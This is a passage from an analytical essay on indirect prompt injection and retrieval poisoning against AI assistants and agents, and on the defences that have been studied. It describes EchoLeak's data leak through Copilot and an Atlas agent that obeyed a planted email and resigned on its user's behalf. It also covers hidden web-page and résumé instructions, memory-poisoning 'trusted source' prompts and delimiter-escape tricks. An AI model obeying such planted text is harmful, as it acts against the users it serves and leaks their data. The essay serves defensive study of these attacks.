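The email also asked the recipient never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of its citations, so a user who checked them would not have found it. According to Reddy and Gujral, the user would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image.

The attack could have leaked anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and retrieved files. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives its severity score as 9.3 out of 10. But Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before it was publicly disclosed on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, and confirmed that no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. It targeted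 a real product, although the only known attack was the demonstration.

According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips the less common links and embedded images from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. Removing the links blocks one way for data to get out, but it doesn't stop the model from following an email's instructions. Keeping outside messages away is more thorough, but Copilot then misses genuine messages from customers and suppliers.

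It is unclear whether firms could have protected themselves before the fix. Ravia knew of no setting that would have prevented the attack, while Aim Security says on its *EchoLeak* page that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. Both may be right if the setting was introduced with the fix. Aim Security's claim that existing public guardrails don't work calls for some caution, because the company offers its own guardrails against this type of attack.

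### A planted email and a browser agent

Copilot could not send emails itself, so the researchers had to find another way to get the data out. By contrast, OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, can act directly in agent mode, viewing pages, clicking and typing as the user would. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a language model to attack the browser's agent, using reinforcement learning to reward successful attempts. Before settling on an attack, the attacking model could try it in a simulator and read the agent's reasoning, which outside attackers can't see.

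In one demonstration, the attacking model placed an email in the user's inbox with an instruction to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent found the email while working on this, treated the instruction as authoritative and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply. The attack didn't depend on predicting a question or ranking in the top five, because the agent read the inbox as part of its work.

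OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks, released it to all Atlas users and strengthened the safeguards around it. It gives no attack success rates from before and after the update, so the size of the improvement is unknown. OpenAI also designs its agents to ask for confirmation before actions such as sending an email, but it doesn't explain whether the agent asked in this case.

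### Instructions on public web pages

An attacker who plants an instruction on a web page can't choose the target, as the sender of an email can, and has to wait for an assistant to read the page. Google and the security firm Forcepoint both published reports on such pages in April 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google used a repository of two to three billion crawled pages per month. It looked at static websites, including blogs, forums and comment sections, but not social media.

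Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes a Google report that found little sophistication in the attacks, most of which seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual website owners. Some pages contained commands for AI assistants to delete all the files on their users' computers, but Google thought these were unlikely to work. The number of cases Google classed as malicious rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but this relative increase doesn't show how common malicious pages are. Because Google searched for known attacks, it was more likely to find crude commands than instructions written as ordinary advice, like those in the EchoLeak email.

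Some people who plant instructions have clearer commercial aims. OffSeq's *Web-Based Indirect Prompt Injection Observed in the Wild* summarises a March 2026 study by Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 identified 22 techniques for planting instructions in pages, including ways to hide them from human visitors. It also reported attempts to manipulate search rankings and the first observed case of someone trying to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. Such an advertiser doesn't need a high search ranking, because the review software has to read the page. If the instruction works, it harms people who later see an advertisement that the reviewer should have rejected.

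None of these counts shows that a model followed an instruction. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one of the first large-scale studies of the subject, notes that earlier work had demonstrated such attacks in controlled settings but left their real-world impact unclear.

Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* (2026) describes a small test run in June 2026. The testers put the same hidden instruction on twelve otherwise unlinked pages, one for each assistant. The assistants, which included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity, were ordinary consumer versions with default settings. One obeyed the instruction, and three warned the user.

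The testers pasted each address into the chat by hand, so the test doesn't show whether an assistant would have found the page through search. They also made the instruction easy to recognise by openly stating that it was one. The testers point out that a real attacker would disguise it, so the one-in-twelve figure may well understate the risk from a careful attack.

### Search optimisation, generative engine optimisation and poisoning

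Website owners have long written pages to rank higher in search engines, for example by using the words that customers search for. Generative engine optimisation, a term Pranjal Aggarwal and co-authors introduced in 2023, aims to get a page or brand into the answers that AI systems write. Google's 2026 guide for website owners treats it as part of ordinary search optimisation. It has also become a business, and Profound, which tracks how brands appear in AI answers, raised $96 million in February 2026.

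Whether a page is optimisation or an attack depends on what it contains. Suppose a rival shop publishes a page called "How long do I have to return a coat?" If the page accurately compares several shops' return periods, it is optimisation and may help the customer. If it falsely says that the first shop refuses all refunds, it is corpus poisoning. If it contains a hidden sentence instructing AI assistants to recommend the rival's coats, it is an indirect prompt injection.

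A retriever could rank all three versions about equally. To separate optimisation from poisoning, an operator therefore has to check whether the claims are true and whether any of the text is meant for the model instead of the reader. Some pages are still hard to classify after these checks, such as a company's product comparison that contains only true statements but leaves out every test its product lost.

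One practice in this grey area is to use website buttons to ask AI assistants to remember a company as a trusted source. Microsoft found 31 companies in 14 industries doing this in February 2026. CyberExperts' *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes how it works. A button offers, for instance, to summarise a page with an AI assistant, then opens the assistant with a prompt that the company has written. Most such links are harmless marketing, but some prompts also ask the assistant to save the company's domain as a trusted source. One seller of consent-management software had its buttons ask the assistant to "tag it as a source of expertise for future reference". A security company put a similar prompt behind an "Ask Grok" button on pages that compared it with its competitors.

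The prompt reaches the assistant through the user's click, not through retrieval. But if the assistant saves the request in its long-term memory, it can retrieve that request in later conversations and favour that company. Little about the saved request marks it as untrustworthy, because it arrived as the user's own message.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the practice as memory poisoning. The company may really be an expert and its prompt may contain nothing false, so the stronger objection is that a user who asked for a summary may have got a lasting preference she didn't choose. Microsoft's figure counts the companies that tried this, not how many assistants saved the request or how many answers changed.

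### Whether a complete fix is possible

Security organisations and developers have become fairly open about the limits of prevention. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, puts prompt injection first on its 2025 list of the main risks for applications that use language models. Its entry, *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, says it is unclear whether any foolproof method of prevention exists. OWASP attributes this to the element of chance in how models work. This explanation seems incomplete, because a model that always chose the most probable token would still read instructions and retrieved text as one sequence.

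OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* deals with RAG more directly. It warns that poisoned data can come from insiders or unverified suppliers, and that poisoning can be unintentional. In its main example, a job applicant hides white text on a white background in a résumé, telling the model to recommend the applicant. OWASP advises operators to use software that detects hidden text and to validate every document before adding it to the store, but doesn't claim that these steps are enough. The entry also mentions a problem closer to staleness, in which a model fails to replace what it learned in training with newer retrieved data.

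The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave a more fundamental reason for doubt in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, compares prompt injection with a much older attack in which someone enters a database command in a field meant for data. Language models lack the separation between commands and data that protects databases, so he thinks prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" as SQL injection can be.

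David C prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Since the operator can't remove this weakness, he recommends fixed rules outside the model that limit the damage. He cites a principle from a discussion on X that a model should drop to the privileges of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The shop's assistant could then no longer pay refunds once it had read a forum post. If an operator can't accept the remaining risk, he adds, a language model may be the wrong tool. He also fears a repeat of SQL injection, which became rare only after a decade of compromises and data leaks.

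OpenAI reached a similar conclusion two weeks later in its post on Atlas, which called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI argues that attackers adapt, as scammers do. It puts most of its effort into finding attacks before attackers do and training the model to resist them, whereas David C relies more on limits that still hold when the model fails. But OpenAI also advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible and to give it narrow tasks, which limits the damage in much the same way.

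OWASP's next edition, from 4 August 2026, is more definite than its 2025 entry. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP now advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to restrict what the model may do and where its outputs can go. Prompt injection is still first on the list, and vector and embedding weaknesses are ninth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (2026).

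For this edition, OWASP compared practitioners' votes with recorded incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the foundation collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them with enough detail to classify. Prompt injection ranks first because of the practitioners' votes, and by incidents alone it would not have made the top ten. OWASP explains that teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This may be true, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried or if victims hadn't noticed, as an EchoLeak victim might not have.

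Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh on the list, and it ranked far higher in the incident record than in the practitioners' vote. OWASP defines it as incorrect or misleading output that seems credible enough to influence a decision, which would include telling a customer in October that she has 60 days to return her coat. One recommended remedy is to base answers on authoritative, current sources. The category also includes hallucinations, so it doesn't show how many incidents came from outdated documents.

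## Defences that filter sources or compare them

A false notice about refunds looks like any other notice and may contain no instruction for software to detect. An operator can try to stop it by controlling who writes to the sources, checking retrieved passages for signs that someone planted them, or comparing the passages with each other. Comparison offers the strongest guarantee, but it can also cause the system to keep giving an outdated answer after the facts change.

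### Deciding what enters the store

The most direct defence is to leave the forum out. If the shop uses only pages written by its own staff, the fraudster needs a job there or access to an employee's account. An operator who needs outside text can keep a list of approved sources instead, but approving a site means trusting everyone who can write to it, which for Wikipedia includes all of its editors.

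Such rules work only if each passage keeps its provenance after software splits and embeds the document. If the shop learns that someone has taken over an employee's account, it can then remove every passage from that account. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) add in *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* that provenance leaves an audit trail. But if an employee believes the false notice and repeats it in a help article, the record correctly names the employee as the article's source and raises no suspicion.

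Researchers have paid more attention to attacks than to these controls. In *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 152 papers and found that data poisoning was the largest topic, at 28.4 percent, compared with 14.9 percent for general defence frameworks. Of the four defences that Xu and colleagues place in the document store, only two work in advance. These are D-RAG, which decentralises provenance and access control, and Proof-Carrying Answers, which uses cryptography to tie an answer to its evidence. The other two, RAG-Forensics and *Who Taught the Lie?*, trace a bad answer back to the passages responsible, so they help only after someone has noticed the bad answer.

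Cryptography could expose a passage that an attacker altered after retrieval, but it can't show that the original page was true, because a valid signature on a false page only proves who signed it.

### Searching for signs of planting

Some filters look for text that reads unnaturally. They measure its perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the words hard to predict:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1})\right)$$

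Here N is the number of tokens and xᵢ is the token at position i. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Strings of odd words that an attacker has optimised for retrieval tend to have high perplexity, but a language model can write a false passage with perplexity similar to that of a genuine one. In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) found considerable overlap between the perplexities of clean and planted texts, contrary to an earlier claim that they differed markedly.

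TrustRAG filters retrieved passages by looking for duplication. An attacker who generates five texts for one question usually gets five similar texts, so their embeddings lie close together. TrustRAG sorts the passages into two groups by embedding and treats an unusually tight group as suspicious. Before removing the group, it also checks how much wording the passages share, because a legitimate passage can end up in the same group as a planted one.

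Zhou and colleagues report how the filter handles both planted and legitimate passages. They tested it on three question collections with three embedding models, retrieving five passages per question. F1 combines the share of planted passages that the filter removes with the share of removed passages that were planted, with a perfect score of 100.

| Planted for each question | F1 for finding them | Honest passages removed |
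|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 12–33% |
| One | 2–10 | 14–34% |
| Two | 67–90 | 9–31% |

The filter works reasonably well against two or more planted texts but almost never finds one planted alone. Zhou and colleagues accept this weakness because, without the wording check, the filter removed about half of the legitimate passages when there was no attack. An attacker who knows about the filter can therefore plant just one text, as CorruptRAG does.

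The false alarms matter because most questions involve no attack. At these rates, the filter removes an average of 0.6 to 1.7 legitimate passages from an ordinary set of five. In the tests without an attack, the effect of clustering alone on accuracy ranged from a 2-point gain to a 6-point loss. The loss could be larger in a firm's document store, where the removed passage may be the only one that states the relevant rule.

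Honest passages can also resemble each other. If the shop repeats its 30-day rule on ten pages to protect it from forum posts, those pages may form the kind of tight group that the filter removes. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) clusters the whole document store before it selects passages, and excludes documents too close to the centre of a cluster. Successive versions of the same returns page would probably lie close together too. SeCon-RAG also filters by meaning and removes remaining conflicts when the model answers.

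### Checking passages against the model's memory

To catch passages that clustering misses, TrustRAG prompts the model to write a note of fewer than 50 words about the question from what it learned in training, or to reply that it doesn't know. The model then compares this note with the retrieved passages, discards those that conflict or seem irrelevant, and answers from whichever source it judges more reliable.

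This check provides most of the protection. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, where the attack was one PoisonedRAG text per question.

| Defence | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 26% | 73% |
| Clustering | 65% | 43% | 50% |
| Clustering and memory check | 82% | 82% | 9% |

The model still answered 83 percent of questions correctly when the attacker planted five texts and the system retrieved the top five passages. Few genuine passages can have remained in those results, so the model probably answered many of the questions from parametric memory. The same model answered 70 percent correctly without retrieval.

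The shop can't expect the same protection, since the model probably never learned its rules. If the model did learn the 60-day rule in training, the check could do harm, because the new returns page would conflict with what it learned. The prompt tells the model to exclude conflicting documents and prefer the most consistent ones, and several old help articles would agree with the 60-day rule. The defence is most reliable for facts that were public before training and haven't changed since, but a model needs retrieval least for those facts.

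### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, without trying to identify planted passages. A planted passage can corrupt the answer drawn from it, but it can't affect the answers drawn from other passages because the model doesn't read them together.

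RobustRAG reads retrieved passages one at a time, as the 2020 system of Lewis and colleagues did. In the earlier system, a single passage with a high retrieval weight could decide the answer. RobustRAG ignores these weights, because an attacker can influence them, and limits how much any one passage can contribute. It can combine the answers from separate passages in three ways.

For multiple-choice questions, it counts votes. This doesn't work for free text, where "Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words, so RobustRAG can count keywords instead. Each answer contributes each of its keywords once, however often it repeats them. The software keeps the keywords that occur in at least μ answers:

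$$\mu=\min(\alpha n,\beta)$$

Here n is the number of passages from which the model gave an answer instead of "I don't know", and α and β are settings, which are 0.2 and 3 for short answers. The model then writes the final answer from the surviving keywords without seeing the passages. If all ten passages yield an answer, μ is 2, and one planted passage can't add a new keyword by itself. If only five do, μ is 1, so it can. A firm's store may well have fewer than five passages that answer a given question.

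The third method works while the model writes. For each possible next token, the software adds up the probabilities that the model gives it under each passage. If the highest total exceeds the second highest by more than a threshold η, the software chooses the token with the highest total. Otherwise, it uses the token that the model would choose without retrieval. Each passage can add at most 1 to a token's total, since a probability can't exceed 1.

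### The voting condition

Suppose the model chooses its answer by a vote among ten passages, with seven supporting one answer and three supporting another. If an attacker alters one of the seven to support the other answer, the original answer still wins six to four. If the attacker alters two, the vote is tied at five each.

The general condition starts with the passages that the attacker doesn't control. Let k′ be the number he does control, and let v₁ and v₂ be the votes for the winner and the runner-up among the remaining passages. He can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up, so the winner is safe if

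$$v_1-v_2>k'$$

With one altered passage, the other nine split six to three, so the lead of 3 is greater than the number of altered passages. With two altered passages, the other eight split five to three, so the lead of 2 only equals that number.

These are the worst cases, because both altered passages had supported the winner. An attacker who can only add passages displaces the lowest-ranked ones. If the two displaced passages had supported the losing answer, the remaining vote is seven to one, and two planted passages cannot change the result.

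The condition holds whatever the attacker writes, even if the attacker knows the question, the model and the defence. Xiang and colleagues can therefore issue a certificate, a proof that no attack within the limit can change a correct answer into a wrong one. For the keyword method, they work out which keywords an attacker could add or remove and check the model's answer for every combination. For the method that adds probabilities, a token is certain to be chosen if its lead in total probability across the passages the attacker does not control exceeds η + k′.

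The certificate describes performance on a test set. Computing it requires the original, uncorrupted passages and the correct answer, so an operator can't check whether the reply to a particular customer is certified. The operator also has to assume a value for k′.

### What the certificate covers and what it costs

Xiang and colleagues retrieved ten passages per question with Google Search and certified the answers against one planted passage. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B. RealtimeQA is a collection of questions about recent news.

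| Test and method | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice, votes | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers, keywords | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions, keywords | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Natural Questions, probabilities | 57% | 53% | 36% |
| Biographies, keywords (score out of 100) | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

RobustRAG loses little accuracy on questions with short answers but nearly ten points on biographies, where keywords leave out much of the detail. The certificate covers most multiple-choice questions but only about a third of those with short answers.

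RobustRAG did better against actual attacks than its certified accuracy, which is a lower bound. With one PoisonedRAG passage among the ten, the keyword method answered 55 percent of Natural Questions queries correctly, and the attack succeeded on 9 percent, compared with 38 percent for ordinary RAG. Certified accuracy falls as the number of planted passages grows, and it reaches zero when an attacker controls five of the ten. Xiang and colleagues point out that even a person couldn't find the right answer from the passages alone if the planted ones outnumbered the useful genuine ones.

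The keyword method did less well in an outside test. When Zhou and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o, accuracy without an attack fell from 76 to 45 percent on Natural Questions and from 82 to 54 percent on HotpotQA. They were promoting a competing defence, but there are good reasons to expect a loss of accuracy in their setting. They retrieved only five passages from a fixed collection, and few of those may state the answer, whereas a web search often returns several pages that repeat it. HotpotQA also requires facts from more than one article, and a model that reads each passage alone may never see those facts together. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that they designed RobustRAG for questions that a single passage can answer.

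Estimates of RobustRAG's speed also differ. Xiang and colleagues found that it took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG. Zhou and colleagues measured 11 to 12 times as long for the keyword method and about twice as long for TrustRAG.

Reading passages in small groups recovers some of the lost accuracy. With another model, Mistral-7B, adding up probabilities had lowered accuracy on the short RealtimeQA questions by seven points, and reading passages in groups of three removed this loss. But ten passages make only four groups, so one planted passage corrupts a quarter of the votes instead of a tenth.

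A later method, *PRA-RAG* (2026), draws several overlapping subsets of three from eight retrieved passages and combines their embeddings instead of counting words. In its default test, one of the eight passages is planted. If every subset is equally likely, 37.5 percent of them contain that passage. With two planted passages, most subsets (64 percent) would contain at least one.

All these limits are on the number of passages, not the number of attackers. Xiang and colleagues expect k′ to be small in web search, because one attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. That doesn't hold for the shop's forum, where one person can write many posts. If each passage still has its provenance, the shop could allow one vote per author or per source, but the fraudster could then open more accounts.

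### When the majority is out of date

Suppose the ten passages come from the shop's own pages, and the return period has just changed. Seven pages still give 60 days and three give 30. The vote goes to 60 days by seven to three, the same margin that blocked an attacker. If the employee corrects one more page, the old answer still wins by six to four. A second correction ties the vote, and the customer gets the current rule only after a third.

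The voting rule can't distinguish the employee from the fraudster, because both change a few passages so that they contradict the rest. The certificate guarantees that a few changed passages won't affect the answer. In the first days after a change, a correct new statement is usually in the minority, so a defence that resists every small minority also keeps the correction out of the answer.

A simple model shows how long this can last. Suppose ten websites state a rule, the rule changes, and each site corrects its page after a random delay of 30 days on average, independently of the others. After t days, the probability that a given page is correct is p = 1 − e^(−t/30). The vote gives the new answer if at least six pages are correct:

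$$P=\sum_{j=6}^{10}\binom{10}{j}p^{\,j}(1-p)^{10-j}$$

| Days since the change | One page is correct | The vote gives the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21% | under 1% |
| 21 | 50% | 39% |
| 30 | 63% | 71% |
| 60 | 86% | 99% |

During the first three weeks, a customer would do better with one page chosen at random than with the vote. After that, the vote is more reliable than any single page, so voting helps against isolated errors as well as attacks when facts haven't changed recently. We can't tell from the main RobustRAG results how much recent changes affect voting in practice, because questions whose answers had just changed aren't reported separately.

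Isolation also makes the problem worse because the model can't compare an old page with a new one. Even if the new page explains that the rule changed on 1 September, it counts only as one more vote for the answer "30 days".

Xiang and colleagues deliberately don't use dates to give newer passages more votes, because attackers can manipulate dates. The shop can instead use a validity record in its own store to remove the seven outdated pages before the vote. This corrects the answer but leaves only three votes. If v pages agree on the current rule and an attacker alters k′ of them, the rule is safe as long as v − k′ > k′. Ten pages can withstand four alterations and three pages can withstand one, but voting can't protect a rule that appears on only one page.

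### Weighting votes by reputation

Another reply is to give reliable sources more votes. Xu and colleagues mention RA-RAG, a system that weights sources by their credibility. The voting condition then uses weights instead of counts:

$$W_1-W_2>\sum_{j\in C}w_j$$

Here C is the set of passages the attacker controls, wⱼ is the weight of passage j, and W₁ and W₂ are the total weights behind the two leading answers among the passages outside C. If every weight is 1, this reduces to the earlier condition.

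Suppose one of the three pages with the 30-day rule is the official returns page. If it has a weight of 6 and every other page has a weight of 1, the new rule wins by eight to seven. The weight has to depend on the page's role, because a general score for the shop's reputation would raise the weight of the seven old articles just as much. This weighting also makes the defence depend more on the returns page. An attacker who alters that page controls six votes with one edit, so the shop has to guard it much more carefully than the others.

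The shop is the right party to set the weights for its own rules, and it could declare that the returns page overrides every help article. That is no longer really a vote, and it works only if someone keeps the page current. But it settles the conflict between seven old pages and one new one without relying on dates that an outsider could forge.

On the open web, nobody has that authority over all the sources. If the operator sets the weights, its judgement about which newspapers or agencies to trust affects every answer, usually without the user's knowledge. Software could instead estimate a source's reliability from how often it agrees with the others. However, this would lower the weight of the first source to correctly report a change, because it disagrees with the rest, and raise the weight of planted sites that repeat each other's claims.

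A single score per source is also too coarse. A government site may be the best source on consumer law but have no information about a particular shop's voluntary 60-day offer. Wikipedia's reputation comes from its articles as a whole, so a single score would give a fraudster's edit from this morning the same weight as a passage that many editors have checked.

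## Defences that separate instructions from retrieved text

The forum post that tells the assistant to collect card numbers contains no claim about refunds, so other passages can't contradict or outvote it. The attack works because the model reads the developer's instructions and the retrieved text as one sequence. Developers have tried to separate the two by marking the retrieved text, training the model to give it less authority, screening it with a second model, and limiting what it can make the application do.

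### Marking retrieved text

The simplest method changes only the prompt. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions developed at Microsoft. In each, the developer tells the model how to recognise retrieved text and never to obey instructions in it.

- Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the text.
- Datamarking puts a symbol throughout the text, for example by replacing every space, so that a returns rule reads "You^have^30^days".
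- Encoding converts the text into a code such as base64, which looks like a random string of letters and digits. The model decodes it while it works.

Hines and colleagues tested these defences on 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without a defence, at least half of the attacks succeeded. A warning in the prompt made almost no difference, and delimiters roughly halved the success rate. Datamarking lowered it to 3.1 percent and encoding to zero. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse on ordinary reading tasks when the text was encoded, so they recommend encoding only for more capable models.

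They advise against plain delimiters because an attacker who learns the symbols can use them. If the fraudster puts the closing symbol in the middle of his forum post, the rest of the post appears to be outside the retrieved text. A marker that changes with every request prevents this. If the marker is five characters drawn at random from a set of 20, he has one chance in 3.2 million of guessing it.

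A poorly chosen code can even help the fraudster. ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so applying it twice restores the original. If the defence encodes retrieved text with ROT13 and the fraudster posts an instruction already in ROT13, the defence converts it into plain English.

It isn't clear why marking works. Hines and colleagues hoped it would make the source of the text more obvious to the model, but acknowledge that they don't fully understand the effect. Google's researchers inserted markers every eight characters into the sender, subject and body of retrieved emails. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that these markers worked mainly by breaking up the phrases that trigger an attack. If so, marking should help less against an instruction that has no typical trigger phrase.

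Later results in *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) fit that explanation. The attacks it tested look like ordinary details of the task, such as a note on a bill that asks for a service charge. With GPT-4o-mini, they succeeded in 28.8 percent of cases without a defence and 34.7 percent with delimiters. Delimiters are a weak defence by themselves, though researchers still use them as a baseline, for instance in *RAISED* (2026).

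### Training models to rank instructions by source

A developer can also train the model to treat instructions differently depending on their source. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) ranked the developer's instructions first, the user's second, and text from web pages and tools last. They then trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it fits the higher-ranking ones. For example, a car sales assistant should agree to speak Spanish if a user asks, but refuse to sell the user a car for a dollar.

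For web pages, Wallace and colleagues used a stricter rule, that the model should ignore every instruction. They rewarded an attacking model when the instructions it inserted into search results misled the target model. GPT-3.5 Turbo then learned to answer as if those instructions were absent. It also became more resistant to instructions in the output of tools not included in the training, but it refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks.

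OpenAI now uses four ranks, with its own system rules above the developer's instructions. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking mathematically. Let A be the set of responses that the higher ranks allow and C the set that satisfies the next instruction. The set of allowed responses then becomes

$$A_{\text{new}}=\begin{cases}A\cap C & \text{if at least one response is in both sets}\\ A & \text{if no response is}\end{cases}$$

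Suppose the shop forbids its assistant to ask for card numbers. No response can satisfy both this rule and the fraudster's post, so the model ignores the post. If he instead writes that assistants should end every answer by recommending his website, and the shop's instructions don't rule this out, a response can satisfy all the instructions. Under a literal reading of the formula, the model should then recommend the website. The stricter rule for web pages prevents this.

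The four ranks also don't distinguish between retrieved sources. The shop's returns page and a forum post both arrive as tool output, the lowest rank. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training with five levels and notes that no published method had gone beyond three or four.

*SecAlign* (2024) trains the model on pairs of answers instead. Each example x contains a real instruction and a text with a planted one. The preferred answer y_w responds to the real instruction and the rejected answer y_l to the planted one. Training minimises

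$$L=-\ln\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w)-g(y_l)\,]\big),\qquad g(y)=\ln\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here p is an answer's probability under the model in training and p₀ is its probability under the original model, so g measures how much more probable the answer has become. β is a setting, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable and the rejected one less probable.

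SecAlign always put the planted instruction at the end of the text, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. When Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tested it on agents in *Meta-SecAlign*, they found that the last instruction was often the user's request, and the model returned nothing. They fixed this by putting about half of the planted instructions at the beginning. They also had the original model write the training answers, so that training would change its style as little as possible.

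The table shows their results on AgentDojo, a test in which agents use tools such as file readers to complete tasks.

| Model and training | Tasks completed without attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, original | 59.8% | 14.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, SecAlign | 6.2% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Meta-SecAlign | 84.5% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, original | 89.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Meta-SecAlign | 87.6% | 2.2% |

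SecAlign's perfect security score means little because its agent does almost nothing, which makes it hard to misuse. Llama's large gain in completed tasks with Meta-SecAlign is unusual. Chen and colleagues link it to the disappearance of faults such as endless loops, whose cause they couldn't establish. Qwen's small loss is probably more typical.

A model with this training must still be able to pass on harmless instructions, such as the one to enclose a receipt. Chen and colleagues tested a similar ability by asking Llama to reword commands without carrying them out. The original model did this correctly 19.8 percent of the time, and the Meta-SecAlign version did so 78.9 percent of the time.

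Resistance to injection also varies with the task. When Chen and colleagues tested commercial models, attacks succeeded against GPT-5 in 0.2 percent of cases on AgentDojo but 52.6 percent on SEP, a test of simpler instruction-following. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 2.3 and 74.6 percent. Answering questions from documents may be closer to the SEP task than to AgentDojo's, so a shop that relies on a developer's figure for agents could overestimate its assistant's resistance. Published defences of all kinds have also done much worse when testers tailored attacks to them.

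### Screening retrieved text

Before the main model receives a retrieved passage, a separate model called a classifier scores how likely the passage is to contain a planted instruction. The operator chooses a threshold, and the software blocks passages that score above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless passages.

Harmless passages far outnumber those with planted instructions, so even a classifier with a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the shop's assistant retrieves 100,000 passages a day and ten contain planted instructions. A classifier that catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless passages would flag nine attacks and about 1,000 harmless passages, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

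Wording alone may not reveal an attack. Hines and colleagues give the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars to a certain account, which is harmless if the user types it but an attack if it appears in a document the assistant reads. They also point out that a model may act on instructions an honest author meant for human readers. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier because it read like advice to an employee.

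Weng and colleagues tested a classifier called InjecGuard against their disguised attacks. It reduced attack success from 28.8 to 12.8 percent. When there was no attack, the agent completed 90.0 percent of its tasks with the classifier and 92.5 percent without it. But the classifier blocked at least one action in a fifth of the harmless tasks. The agent evidently found another way to finish most of them, but a simple question-answering system might not be able to try again.

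Software can also check the model's response instead of the retrieved text. Guo and colleagues had a second copy of the model judge whether each response followed the ranking of instructions. This way, the software can stop a harmful response even if nobody recognised the text that caused it.

### How many attempts an attacker gets

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

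$$P=1-(1-p)^n$$

If a defence stops 99 percent of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

In March 2026, Guo and colleagues at OpenAI reported training GPT-5-Mini against an attacking model, which wrote conflicting instructions, tested them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them. A program checked each response, for example to see whether it revealed a PIN that the model had to keep secret. On a fixed set of injection attacks against agents, the model's resistance rose from 44 to 100 percent.

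Guo and colleagues then paid 127 people to attack the model and refine their attempts. For most combinations of model and task type, those who succeeded shared a $510 bounty. The last column of the table gives the formula's result for the average number of attempts.

| Model | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt | Tasks on which an attack succeeded | Expected from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
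| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 1.5% | 36.2% | 39% |
| After training | 52 | 0.4% | 11.7% | 19% |
| After training, with a check on responses | 43 | 0.2% | 7.1% | 8% |

Training made the model much harder to attack, but testers who succeeded on only 0.4 percent of attempts still succeeded on 11.7 percent of tasks. The formula overestimates this share, probably because some tasks were much easier than others and accounted for most of the successes. The human testers gave the model conflicting instructions directly instead of planting text for it to retrieve, so 11.7 percent is not an estimate of how often an attack planted in a forum post would succeed.

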